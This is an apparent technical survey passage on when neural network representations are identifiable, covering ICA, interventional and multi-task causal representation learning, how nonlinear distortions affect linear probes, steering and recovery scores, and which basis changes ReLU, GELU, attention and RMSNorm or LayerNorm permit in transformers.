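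They applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image datasets with known factors, such as the colour and position of objects. *Modularity* measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, while three methods designed to separate factors averaged 0.54 to 0.59. With ICA, modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple rendered shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a robot arm. One method with discrete activations averaged about 0.76 across the datasets.

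This experiment omitted the whitening step in the theorem's procedure. The autoencoders had twice as many neurons as there were factors, so whitening would have amplified the noise in the unused dimensions. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

Their largest test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. A classifier made of decision trees used OpenPhenom's activations to predict whether an experimenter had altered a particular gene, on plates of cells the classifier had not seen. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so their results depend on the choice of axes. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a simple average taken over six genes.

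| Coordinates | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original neurons | 0.690 |
| Whitened, along principal components | 0.717 |
| Whitened, then a random rotation | 0.703 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.733 |

The random rotation is a good control because it keeps all the information that a linear probe could use and changes only the axes. ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher for every gene, so its axes were better than arbitrary ones for this classifier. We cannot tell from the scores whether each axis corresponds to one biological factor, because a coordinate can help a classifier and still mix several factors.

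### Using several tasks to find the axes

Two other approaches work even when the factors are Gaussian or dependent, but they need more than one set of inputs. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) uses many prediction tasks that share the same factors. In each task, every factor either helps cause the target or is partly caused by it, and which factors do which varies between tasks.

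They first train one network on all the tasks, with a separate linear readout for each. The representations of two such networks match up to an invertible linear map if the networks make the same predictions, the activations span all d dimensions, and at least d tasks have linearly independent readouts. The proof resembles the one for language models, with tasks in place of tokens.

The paper's Theorem 3.8 gives conditions that reduce this freedom to permutation and scaling. It assumes that h = Az plus Gaussian noise, where A is invertible and z contains the d factors. The factors must be independent Gaussians given the task t and the target's value y. Each factor then has two parameters, its mean divided by its variance and the inverse of its variance, so each combination of y and t has a list of 2d numbers. The theorem also requires 2d + 1 combinations for which the differences between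 the first list and each of the others are linearly independent. If the fitted model reproduces the true distribution of h given y and t, it then recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling.

The changing variances rule out rotations that mix the factors, as non-Gaussian distributions do in ICA. Suppose we whiten the activations from one task, at one value of the target, so that two factors both have variance 1 and only a rotation by θ is unknown. In another task, one factor changes from a cause to an effect, and the variances become v₁ and v₂. The covariance between the rotated coordinates is then cos θ sin θ (v₁ − v₂). If v₁ and v₂ differ, the coordinates are uncorrelated in both tasks only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

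One of the assumptions conflicts with the causal account, in which causes of the same target are generally dependent once we know its value. For example, if two factors add up to a target of 10, a high value of one implies a low value of the other. Chen and colleagues remove this dependence from their model by averaging over all the weights the causes could have. The simplification seems harmless in their synthetic tests, where the data did contain the dependence. The average correlation between each recovered factor and its true counterpart was about 0.99 or higher with 3 to 50 factors mixed linearly, and between 0.84 and 0.98 with nonlinear mixing.

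They also trained networks to predict 80 properties of superconductors from their chemical formulas. The true factors are unknown, so they measured agreement between five training runs. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.99 for representations with 5 dimensions, 0.97 with 10, 0.85 with 20 and 0.46 with 40. They suggest the 80 properties amount to only 10 to 20 independent tasks, too few to determine the larger representations.

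### Using interventions to find the axes

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses a second dataset in which one factor is held constant. For example, the images might show two balls whose positions influence each other, with the height of one ball fixed in the second dataset.

Their Theorem 2 makes these assumptions:

- Each input is x = g(z), where g is a polynomial of degree p whose coefficient matrix has full column rank. Different settings of the factors therefore give different inputs.
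- The settings of the d factors fill some region of d-dimensional space. In the second dataset, factor zᵢ is constant while the others fill some region of the remaining d − 1 dimensions.
- An autoencoder reconstructs both datasets exactly. Its decoder is also a polynomial of degree p, and its activations fill some region of d-dimensional space.
- One of the autoencoder's coordinates, ẑₖ, is constant on the second dataset.

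Then ẑₖ = ezᵢ + b for some constants e and b, with e not zero. With one such dataset for each factor, the method recovers every factor up to permutation, scaling and a shift. The researcher needs to know which inputs belong to the same intervention, but not which factor it fixed or at what value.

The proof first shows that each ẑₖ is a weighted sum of all the factors plus a constant. For example, with one factor and p = 2, the decoder contains both ẑ and ẑ², and matching it to g makes each of them a polynomial of degree at most 2 in z. If ẑ had degree 2, ẑ² would have degree 4, so ẑ must be linear in z. On the second dataset, both ẑₖ and zᵢ are constant while the other factors vary in every direction, so the weights on those other factors must be zero.

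The sheared network from the two-neuron example, with activations (x₁ + x₂, x₂), shows how this finds an axis. If an intervention fixes x₁, both neurons still vary with x₂. The only linear combinations that stay constant are multiples of the first neuron minus the second, which gives the readout (1,−1) for the first factor.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that interventions are unnecessary for some data. Their Theorem 4 allows the factors to be statistically dependent, but requires that any value of one can occur with any value of another. If the factors are also bounded and fill their ranges, the possible pairs of values form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating this rectangle by 45 degrees tilts its sides away from the axes, and shearing it produces a slanted parallelogram. Requiring the learned coordinates to form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes therefore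 leaves only permutation, scaling and shifts.

The experiments support both theorems where their assumptions hold. On polynomial data with six or ten factors, the average correlation between matched coordinates and factors rose from 0.60 to 0.80 for the autoencoder's own coordinates to between 0.95 and 1.00 after a linear map chosen using the interventions. The method without interventions reached 0.91 to 0.99 when the factors varied independently, but only 0.59 to 0.73 when causal links between the factors restricted which values could occur together. For images of two balls, which a polynomial does not generate, one intervention per factor gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.43, and nine gave 0.81 to 0.88.

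Moderate correlations are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because an equal mixture of two independent factors has a correlation of 0.71 with each. Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that such scores measure recovery correctly only when the data and the network meet specific conditions.

### The recovered axes need not be the network's neurons

All of these methods add a step that finds new coordinates, and the theorems apply to those coordinates. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoder's original neurons matched the factors poorly, even though a linear map could recover the factors almost perfectly. If the decoder begins with a linear operation, rotating the activations and adjusting the decoder gives an equally good autoencoder whose neurons lie on different axes. We therefore cannot determine from assumptions about the data alone which factor, if any, a particular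 neuron represents. That would require the architecture or the training process to favour particular axes.

ICA also assumes that there are exactly as many factors as neurons. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that dictionary learning, a closely related method, allows more components than observed variables. If a layer represents more factors than it has neurons, no change of coordinates can give each factor its own axis.

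For each factor it finds, ICA gives two vectors in the network's original coordinates. If W is the matrix that turns activations into recovered factors, row i of W is the readout vector for factor i, and column i of W⁻¹ is its activation vector, the direction in which the factor moves the activations. A researcher can use these vectors to check whether the factor has its own neuron. If every neuron tracked exactly one factor, each row of W would have a single nonzero entry. If a row has many large entries, reading that factor requires combining many neurons, and a researcher may learn little about the factor from the inputs that most activate any one of them.

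## Elementwise nonlinear distortion and what it does to probes and differences

The methods that recover factors up to permutation and scaling assume that a linear map mixed the factors, or restrict the decoder so tightly that only linear maps remain. In real data, the map from factors to data is often nonlinear, as when turning an object changes the pixels of a photograph. If that map can be any smooth invertible function, we can at best recover each factor up to an invertible function of its own, such as its cube or logarithm.

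### A factor has no natural units

Suppose a function f draws pictures of discs from two factors, radius and brightness. We could equally describe each disc by its area. A function that first converts area back to radius and then applies f draws exactly the same pictures. In general, if x = f(z), and φ applies a separate invertible function to each factor, then

x = f(z) = (f∘φ⁻¹)(φ(z)).

If φ and its inverse are smooth, f∘φ⁻¹ is as smooth and invertible as f, so the pictures give no reason to prefer radius to area.

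Restricting f can remove this freedom. If f must be linear, f∘φ⁻¹ is linear only when φ is linear too, so only the scale of each factor remains unknown. The polynomial decoders of Ahuja and colleagues work similarly, because a decoder that received the cube of a factor would have to take a cube root, which no polynomial does.

A continuous invertible function of one variable either always increases or always decreases. Each recovered coordinate is therefore an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense, except that its order may be reversed.

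### Independence does not find the factors

Independent component analysis recovers independent non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this fails for nonlinear mixtures when the mixing function is unrestricted, because there are always infinitely many solutions and most of them mix the factors.

The result generalizes a construction that Darmois published in 1952, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe. Take any function of the data as the first coordinate, u. Let v be a second quantity which, together with u, determines the data. Now replace v by its rank among cases with the same u:

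r = P(V < v | U = u).

For every value of u, a tenth of the cases have r below 0.1, half have r below 0.5, and so on. The distribution of r is uniform whatever u is, so r is independent of u. As long as the distributions have positive densities, u and r together determine v, so we also lose no information.

For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent factors with exponential distributions of mean 1. Take their total, u = s₁ + s₂, as the first coordinate. Given the total, s₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and u, so its rank is simply its share, s₂/u. We can then apply an increasing function to each coordinate separately to give it the same exponential distribution as the original factors:

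c₁ = u − ln(1 + u), c₂ = ln(1 + s₂/s₁).

The new pair has the same joint distribution as (s₁, s₂), but each coordinate depends on both factors. The inputs (1,2) and (2,1) both have c₁ = 1.61, and (1,2) and (2,4) both have c₂ = 1.10. A network with c₁ and c₂ as its neurons would pass every test of independence.

Since the first coordinate can be anything, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the factors. For example, the brightness of a single pixel could count as a factor in a dataset of photographs.

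Extra information about the data can rule out these solutions. Suppose we have a recording in several known segments, and the distribution of each factor changes between segments while f stays the same. In the simplest model that Hyvärinen and colleagues discuss, the log density of factor i in segment τ is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i}qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant. The log density of the data also contains a term for how much f stretches space. Subtracting the log density in a reference segment removes both this term and bᵢ, since neither changes between segments. This leaves

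Σ (λ_{τ,i} − λ_{0,i}) qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant.

Segments play the same role here as tokens do in the argument for language models. If there are enough of them and they vary sufficiently, they determine the values of qᵢ up to a linear map, which linear ICA can then resolve.

The method recovers qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ. If the factors are Gaussian with mean zero and only their variances change, qᵢ is the square, so the method cannot distinguish a factor value of 2 from −2. This result is weaker than elementwise recovery, where every map is invertible. When the factors are time series with enough dependence between one moment and the next, other proofs show that each factor can be recovered up to an increasing or decreasing function.

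### Interventions do not supply units either

Experiments give stronger information than passive observation and can separate the factors even when the factors influence one another. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, assume several datasets that share a mixing function. Each intervention replaces the mechanism that produces one factor, cutting that factor off from its causes. With two datasets per factor, each from a different intervention on it, they recover the factors up to permutation and elementwise invertible maps. The researcher must know which datasets form a pair, but need not know which factor each pair concerns.

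For two factors, one intervention on each and a dataset without interventions are enough under further conditions. Let ψ be the unknown map from the learned coordinates z to the true factors, and compare the dataset without interventions to the one with an intervention on the first factor. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same stretching term, so this term cancels in their ratio:

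q̃₁(z₁)/q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁(z))/p₁(ψ₁(z)).

Here q₁ and p₁ are the densities of the first learned coordinate and the first true factor, and the tilde marks the intervention. The left side does not depend on z₂. If the ratio on the right always rises or always falls as the factor increases, ψ₁ cannot depend on z₂ either. The first true factor is therefore a function of the first learned coordinate alone. (A separate condition rules out models that attribute the intervention to the wrong factor.)

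The same paper shows that no interventions of this kind can identify the factors more precisely without further assumptions. For any elementwise distortion of the factors, every intervention on the true factors has a counterpart on the distorted ones that affects the same number of factors and produces the same data. For example, setting a factor to 2 produces the same images as setting its cube to 8. An experimenter who also knows that the factor was set to 2, perhaps from a thermometer, has information about units that the images do not contain.

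*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know which datasets form a pair, but it still guarantees recovery of the factors only up to permutation and elementwise invertible maps. The paper calls this "perfect" recovery, but a factor recovered in this sense can be badly distorted.

In simulations with 50 two-factor systems, von Kügelgen and colleagues found correlations close to 1 between the recovered and true factors when the model had the right causal graph and intervention targets. This is closer than the theorem guarantees, probably because the simulated mechanisms were linear and Gaussian. If a fitted model also assumes Gaussian factors, a continuous elementwise map can only rescale and shift them, since any other map would make them non-Gaussian.

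### What survives

Each neuron still depends on only one factor after an elementwise map, so the question of which neuron tracks which factor has the same answer up to renumbering. Functions of independent variables are also independent. Mutual information, which measures dependence of any kind, stays the same as well. It is the average logarithm of

p(z₁,z₂) / (p(z₁)p(z₂)),

and a change of units in either factor divides the top and bottom of this ratio by the same number.

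Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a similar cancellation to show that the strength of a causal influence is invariant. They measure the influence of one factor on another by cutting the connection between them, feeding the second factor an independent copy of the first, and computing the KL divergence between the original distribution and the new one. This lets us compare the strengths of two causal links without knowing the factors' units, but not predict the exact outcome of an intervention.

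| Claim | Effect of an elementwise nonlinear map |
| --- | --- |
| Some neuron depends only on temperature | Stays true or false |
| Two neurons are independent | Stays true or false |
| Two neurons share 0.3 bits of information | Stays true or false |
| One input has a higher temperature than another | Stays true or false once the sign is fixed |
| A threshold on one neuron separates two classes | Stays true or false |
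| A linear probe on several neurons separates two classes | Can change |
| Two neurons have a correlation of 0.5 | Can change |
| Two differences between activations are parallel | Can change |
| Adding a vector raises temperature equally on all inputs | Can change |

The claims about order and thresholds require each function φ to be increasing or decreasing. If φ is increasing, "temperature above 20" becomes "activation above φ(20)". Decision trees use only such thresholds, so each tree has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. This is not generally true under linear maps.

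Correlations change even in simple cases. If two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.5, their cubes have a correlation of 0.35.

### Cubing breaks a linear probe

Suppose two neurons encode two factors, and a property is present when their activations are (2,2) but absent at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3). A linear probe that adds the two activations gives 4 for (2,2) and at most 3 for the others, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them.

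Now cube both neurons. The four points become (8,8), (0,0), (27,0) and (0,27), and

(8,8) = (11/27)(0,0) + (8/27)(27,0) + (8/27)(0,27).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so (8,8) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points. Any linear probe's score at (8,8) is the same weighted average of its scores at the corners. This average cannot exceed all three corner scores, so no linear probe can separate the point from the corners. The old probe becomes the rule ∛h₁ + ∛h₂ > 3.5, whose boundary is a curve.

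Failure of a linear probe therefore does not show that a layer lacks the information, or even that it mixes the factors. In this example each factor has its own neuron, both before and after cubing. (Strictly, the inverse of cubing is not smooth at zero, which the theorems above require. Using h³ + 0.001h instead fixes this and makes almost no difference to the example.)

Elementwise distortion mostly concerns the relation between a network and the true factors, or between separately trained networks. We usually cannot rewrite a single network this way, because the next layer would have to invert the distortion before multiplying by its weights (to undo cubing, for example, it would take cube roots), and standard layers have no such step. So it may be sound to claim that a property can be linearly decoded from a layer of one network, but claiming that the property is a linear function of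 the true factors needs more evidence, because that depends on the factors' units.

### Cubing makes equal steps unequal

Suppose a neuron holds the cube of a factor, and we steer by adding 1 to the neuron. If the factor is 1, the neuron goes from 1 to 2, and the factor rises by about 0.26, to ∛2. If the factor is 2, the neuron goes from 8 to 9, and the factor rises by about 0.08, to ∛9. For a small addition ε, the factor moves by about ε/(3z²), where z is its current value. If the neuron were a linear function of the factor, the same addition would move the factor by the same amount at any value.

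A steering vector made from one pair of inputs can therefore be the wrong size for another. Adding 7 to the neuron moves the factor from 1 to 2, but the same addition moves the factor from 0 to 1.91 or from 2 to 2.47. It moves the factor in the right direction each time and doesn't change the other factors.

A nonlinear distortion can reverse even the direction of a difference between averages over inputs. Suppose the factor is 2 on each of three prompts with some property and 0, 1 and 4 on three prompts without it. The averages are 2 and 1.67, so adding the first minus the second raises the factor. After cubing, the averages are 8 and 21.7, and adding the same difference lowers the factor. The medians keep their order, at 2 and 1 before cubing and 8 and 1 after.

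Elementwise distortion keeps parallel differences parallel only in special cases. The steps from (1,1) to (2,2) and from (1,2) to (2,3) are both (1,1), but after cubing each coordinate they are (7,7) and (7,19). If only one factor changes, the differences stay parallel because they both lie along that factor's axis, although the ratio of their lengths can change. If many word pairs differed by parallel vectors in several factors at once, that would therefore be evidence about units as well as directions.

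### Scores that confuse distortion with mixing

When researchers know the true factors, as in simulated data, they usually use a single score to summarize how well a representation recovers them. Joshi and colleagues found that the common scores often fail to show what kind of map relates the representation to the factors. They built representations directly from sampled factors instead of training networks, so any error came from the scoring method. Their encoder E1 rescales each factor, E2 applies a nonlinear function to each, and E3 mixes them linearly.

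The most popular score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each factor with one neuron to maximize the average absolute correlation. Its Pearson version measures linear correlation, and its Spearman version uses ranks. Another common score, R², is the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the neurons explains.

The table shows what these scores would be with unlimited data for two Gaussian factors of variance 1. In the mixed representations, each neuron holds one factor plus half of the other. If the factors have correlation ρ, the Pearson correlation between each neuron and its main factor is (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ), by a formula from Joshi and colleagues.

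| Representation | Correlation between factors | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | R², linear regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1: rescaled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2: cubed | 0 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| E3: mixed | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| E3: mixed | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Pearson MCC scores both mixed representations above the cubed one, although of these three only the cubed one gives each factor its own neuron. Using rank correlation instead fixes this for E2, but not for E3 when the factors are correlated. Linear R² gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixture, so it can support claims about linear probes but not about neurons. A flexible nonlinear regression would give all four representations a perfect score.

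A third score, *DCI disentanglement*, measures whether each neuron helps a trained model predict only one factor. It stayed stable as Joshi and colleagues made E2 more nonlinear, but it fell to near zero for even moderate linear mixing. It therefore cannot distinguish a representation that a linear map could repair from one that has lost the factors. Joshi and colleagues controlled the mixing through the condition number of the mixing matrix, which is an imperfect measure because a rotation has the lowest possible condition number and can still mix every factor.

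With few examples, MCC can be high for pure noise, because the pairing step picks the best of many chance correlations. Random representations with half as many neurons as examples scored 0.83. Researchers who study language models often have far more neurons than examples, which makes the problem worse. R² stayed near zero on noise. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting, as a baseline, every score for a random representation of the same size.

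These problems affect much of the evidence for the theorems. Of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA in a review covering 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. A score near 1 in such a paper may mean that each neuron encodes one factor, or that neurons mix correlated factors. Plotting each neuron against each factor would often distinguish the two cases, because distortion produces a curve and mixing produces a cloud, though the cloud is thin if the factors are highly correlated.

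### Arbitrary invertible maps

Methods that separate only groups of factors can achieve what Li and colleagues call block-level identifiability, in which each block of learned coordinates is an invertible function of one block of true factors. We can then say which factors a block contains, but not which neuron within it holds which factor, because any invertible map can act within the block.

If a single block contains all the factors, the whole representation is known only up to an arbitrary invertible map, and no claim about particular neurons or directions is justified. The exponential example above showed this for neurons. It also holds for directions because, in two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points into any other arrangement. Such a map could place all the true sentences in a dataset on one side of a plane and all the false ones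 on the other, or alternate them along a line so that no linear probe separates them. Causal abstraction, which matches a network to an algorithm, has the same problem if the matching can use arbitrary nonlinear maps.

Some claims about the representation as a whole remain true. Two inputs with the same activation still have the same activation. The mutual information between the layer and a label doesn't change, and neither does the best accuracy an unrestricted classifier could reach from the layer. But if the layer keeps all the information in its input, a classifier could do equally well from the raw pixels, so this accuracy is not evidence of what the network has learned.

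## How activation functions and normalization restrict changes of basis

A network's architecture can restrict the choice of coordinates without any assumptions about the data. A change of coordinates leaves the network's outputs the same only if later operations can compensate for it. A linear layer can compensate for any invertible matrix, but when an activation function or normalization step comes first, this is no longer possible for most matrices.

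### Which matrices pass through an activation function

Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx), where σ applies the same function to every neuron, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. If we replace W with AW, the next layer receives σ(AWx). It can compensate if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

because replacing V with VB⁻¹ then gives the old result. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such A the *intertwiner group* of σ. The activations themselves change by B, which can differ from A.

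A 45-degree rotation applied before ReLU cannot be replaced by a matrix B applied after it. The rotation sends (0,−1) to (0.71,−0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71,0). Without the rotation, ReLU turns (0,−1) into (0,0), and B cannot turn that into (0.71,0) because every matrix maps the zero vector to zero.

We can use similar inputs to determine which matrices pass. Let aⱼ be column j of A, and let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

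1. ReLU sends −eⱼ to zero, so it must also send −aⱼ to zero. A therefore has no negative entries.
2. ReLU sends both eᵢ and eᵢ − eⱼ to eᵢ, so ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) must equal aᵢ. If both columns had a positive entry in the same row, the left side would be smaller in that row. Each row therefore has at most one positive entry.
3. Since A is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column.

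So A must be a permutation with positive scaling. All such matrices satisfy the condition with B = A, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. Godfrey and colleagues work out the group for several other activation functions.

| Activation function | Matrices A that pass | Matrix B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All invertible matrices | A |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive scaling | A |
| Leaky ReLU (negative values times a fixed slope other than 1) | Permutations with positive scaling | A |
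| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Permutations | A |
| Gaussian, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | Signed permutations | A without its signs |
| xᵏ, with k at least 2 | Permutations with nonzero scaling | Each entry of A raised to the power k |

The definition is slightly too strict for real layers, which usually also add a constant. For example, flipping the sign of a sigmoid's input changes its output from s to 1 − s, and the next layer can absorb the extra 1 into its constant.

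*Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes the matrices that can be moved from the input of ReLU, sigmoid or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to its output as permutations times diagonal matrices. For GELU, the diagonal part must be the identity because GELU(2x) is not a multiple of GELU(x). Angles between activation vectors are therefore meaningful in a GELU layer but not in a ReLU layer.

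For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the neuron axes are the only directions that can belong to a finite set preserved by every allowed matrix. For example, the allowed matrices can turn (1,1) into (2,1), (3,1) and so on, so they preserve no finite set of directions that contains (1,1). Unlike independent component analysis, the architecture therefore gives a reason to look at the network's own neurons.

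### Joining trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues first checked the theory on single networks. In a small image classifier, they applied a random matrix just before an activation function, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the matrix was a permutation with positive scaling than when it was a random rotation.

They then used *stitching* to measure how much of the difference between separately trained networks these maps explain. An image goes through the early layers of one network, then a small connecting layer, then the later layers of another. They train only the connecting layer. If the networks differ by a permutation with positive scaling, a connecting layer of that form loses no accuracy.

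In 32 pairs of five-layer classifiers with about 91 percent accuracy, an unrestricted linear connecting layer lost almost no accuracy. A permutation with positive scaling lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the ReLU layers, so permutation and scaling account for much of the difference between runs, though clearly not all. Godfrey and colleagues point out that connecting layers of rank 1 did worse despite having more parameters than the permutations with scaling. This comparison is rather weak because a rank-1 layer passes on only one number for each location in the image, while a permutation passes on everything.

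The results also depended on the architecture. Inside the residual blocks of a small ResNet, where the theory does not apply directly, permutation with scaling did worse than every alternative, including rank 1. Permutation with scaling also lost a lot of accuracy between the layers of a vision transformer. Godfrey and colleagues expected this, because no activation function follows the linear layers there.

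### Where a transformer has more freedom

Transformers apply elementwise activation functions in their MLP blocks, but not to the vectors inside attention heads or in the residual stream. The table lists the changes of basis allowed at each of these places. In it, d_h is the number of coordinates in one attention head.

| Place | Changes that leave outputs the same | Claims about one coordinate | Claims about angles |
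| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Permutation with positive scaling | Pass | Can fail |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Permutation | Pass | Pass |
| Gated MLP neurons | Permutation with nonzero scaling | Pass once the sign is fixed | Can fail |
| Values in a head | GL(d_h) | Can fail | Can fail |
| Queries and keys | GL(d_h) | Can fail | Can fail |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Scaled rotation of each coordinate pair | Can fail | Pass only within a pair |
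| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal maps and overall scaling | Can fail | Pass |

In a gated MLP, each neuron's activation is the product SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are separate linear functions of the input and SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses changes of coordinates to compress language models, explains that a rotation cannot pass through this product because SiLU acts on each entry separately and because multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry does not give the rotated product. Rescaling u can pass through, since multiplying u by a nonzero number c multiplies the activation by c, and the next layer can divide by c. Because c can be negative, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary.

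### Inside an attention head

An attention head turns the vector x at each position into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The scores between positions are dot products of queries with keys, so, as before, replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K leaves the scores the same for any invertible Λ.

The values have a separate freedom of the same size. The head turns its scores into weights αₙ and adds W_O Σ αₙW_V xₙ to the residual stream. Replacing W_V with CW_V and W_O with W_O C⁻¹ gives

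W_O C⁻¹ Σ αₙCW_V xₙ = W_O Σ αₙW_V xₙ,

because C is the same at every position and so comes out of the sum. In models where several heads share the same values, they must also share C.

The weights of an attention layer without rotary encoding can change in no other way without affecting its output, except that the heads can be reordered. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for layers in which every weight matrix has rank d_h and every head has a different query-key product. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads with d_h = 64, so its weights can vary in about 1.2 million independent ways (1 percent of its 124 million parameters) without affecting the output.

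*Rotary position encoding*, which many current models use, removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. It divides their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where R rotates each pair according to the distance between the two positions. After a change of coordinates it is

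(Λq)ᵀR(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀRΛ⁻ᵀk.

This equals the old score for all q and k only if ΛᵀR = RΛᵀ. A matrix that commutes with R at every distance cannot mix the pairs, because different pairs rotate at different speeds. Within each pair, it must have the form [[a,−b],[b,a]], which is a rotation times a scale. That leaves two free numbers per pair, for a total of 64 instead of 4,096 when d_h = 64. Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains in the queries and keys. The encoding is not applied to the values, so it doesn't reduce their freedom.

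As Yao and colleagues point out, the remaining freedom can still change most cosines, because we can stretch each pair of coordinates by a different amount. Only angles within a single pair stay the same.

Training from different random weights can produce different coordinates inside each head. Tran and colleagues took six-layer transformers with four heads, reset the first attention layer and retrained only that layer, several times from different random weights. They then interpolated between the weights of two versions and measured how much the loss rose along the way, since it rises when the versions use different coordinates. Matching the order of the heads left 62 to 91 percent of the rise, compared with 7 to 12 percent when the coordinates inside each head were also aligned.

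The alignment never changes what either network computes, so the separately trained heads must have learned similar functions in different coordinates. But the rest of the network was identical in both versions, which makes agreement much easier. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models on large datasets, alignment did not remove the rise in loss. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses only the rotations within each head and finds that they help when merging separately trained models.

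### What normalization does to the residual stream

If a transformer had no normalization, we could reparametrize the residual stream with any invertible matrix A. We would have to use the same A at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream.

Most transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it. *RMSNorm* computes

N(h)ᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d),

where the *gains* γᵢ are learned numbers, one per coordinate. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The denominator is proportional to the length of h. If A stretches some directions more than others, the denominator changes by a factor that varies between inputs, and no fixed weights can correct for this. A must therefore be an orthogonal map times an overall scale, and the scale cancels in the division. Predictions alone left the last layer's angles undetermined, but no exact reparametrization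 of the residual stream can change its angles when RMSNorm precedes every read.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, studies a stricter requirement, that the normalized activations change by the same matrix Q as the stream and that the gains remain a simple list of d numbers. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains. The new gains Γ′ must satisfy Γ′Qh = QΓh for every h, so

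Γ′ = QΓQᵀ.

The right side has to be diagonal. With gains of 2 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives [[1.5,0.5],[0.5,1.5]], which no list of gains can reproduce because its off-diagonal entries are not zero. If all the gains are different, only signed permutations keep the matrix diagonal, and they reorder the gains without changing their signs.

*LayerNorm*, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which also rules out flipping signs separately. For example, (3,1,2) has mean 2 and becomes (1,−1,0). If we flip the sign of the first coordinate, the mean is 0, so the result is (−3,1,2) rather than (−1,−1,0). Flipping every sign at once works because the mean flips too. Sweeney proves that, under the stricter requirement, LayerNorm allows permutations and one global sign, while RMSNorm with distinct gains allows all signed permutations.

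Equal gains allow rotations among coordinates only if those coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 coordinates with equal gains in a single layer, but no pair with equal gains in every layer.

We can remove the gains' restriction on rotations by absorbing the gains into neighbouring weights. A layer that reads the normalized stream multiplies it by some matrix W, so replacing W with WΓ and setting every gain to 1 leaves the outputs the same. Then Γ = I and QIQᵀ = I, so every orthogonal map Q is allowed again. For LayerNorm, we also have to move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which we can do because it is linear. LayerNorm then acts like RMSNorm.

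The relevant group for a claim about what the network computes is therefore O(d). The claim "coordinate 17 of the residual stream represents French" fails the test because it is not invariant under O(d). The signed permutations matter when someone wants to move a list of coordinates, or the running averages an optimizer keeps for each weight, between versions of a model without changing the format.

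Absorbing the gains also affects where angles can be measured. We can multiply any single gain by 10 and divide the matching column of each reading matrix by 10, which rescales one coordinate of the normalized activations but leaves the stream unchanged. A cosine that passes the test just before a normalization step can therefore fail it just after.

### Checking the groups and matching coordinates

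Sweeney tested the theorem by applying random allowed maps to seven models. These were signed permutations for the five models with RMSNorm, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and permutations for the two with LayerNorm, BERT-base and a vision transformer. No output score changed by more than 0.00013, which is consistent with rounding error. As a control, Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and this changed a score by 105.8. In another control, Sweeney added constant terms to the TinyLlama layers that write to the residual stream but did not transform them, which changed a score by 10.1.

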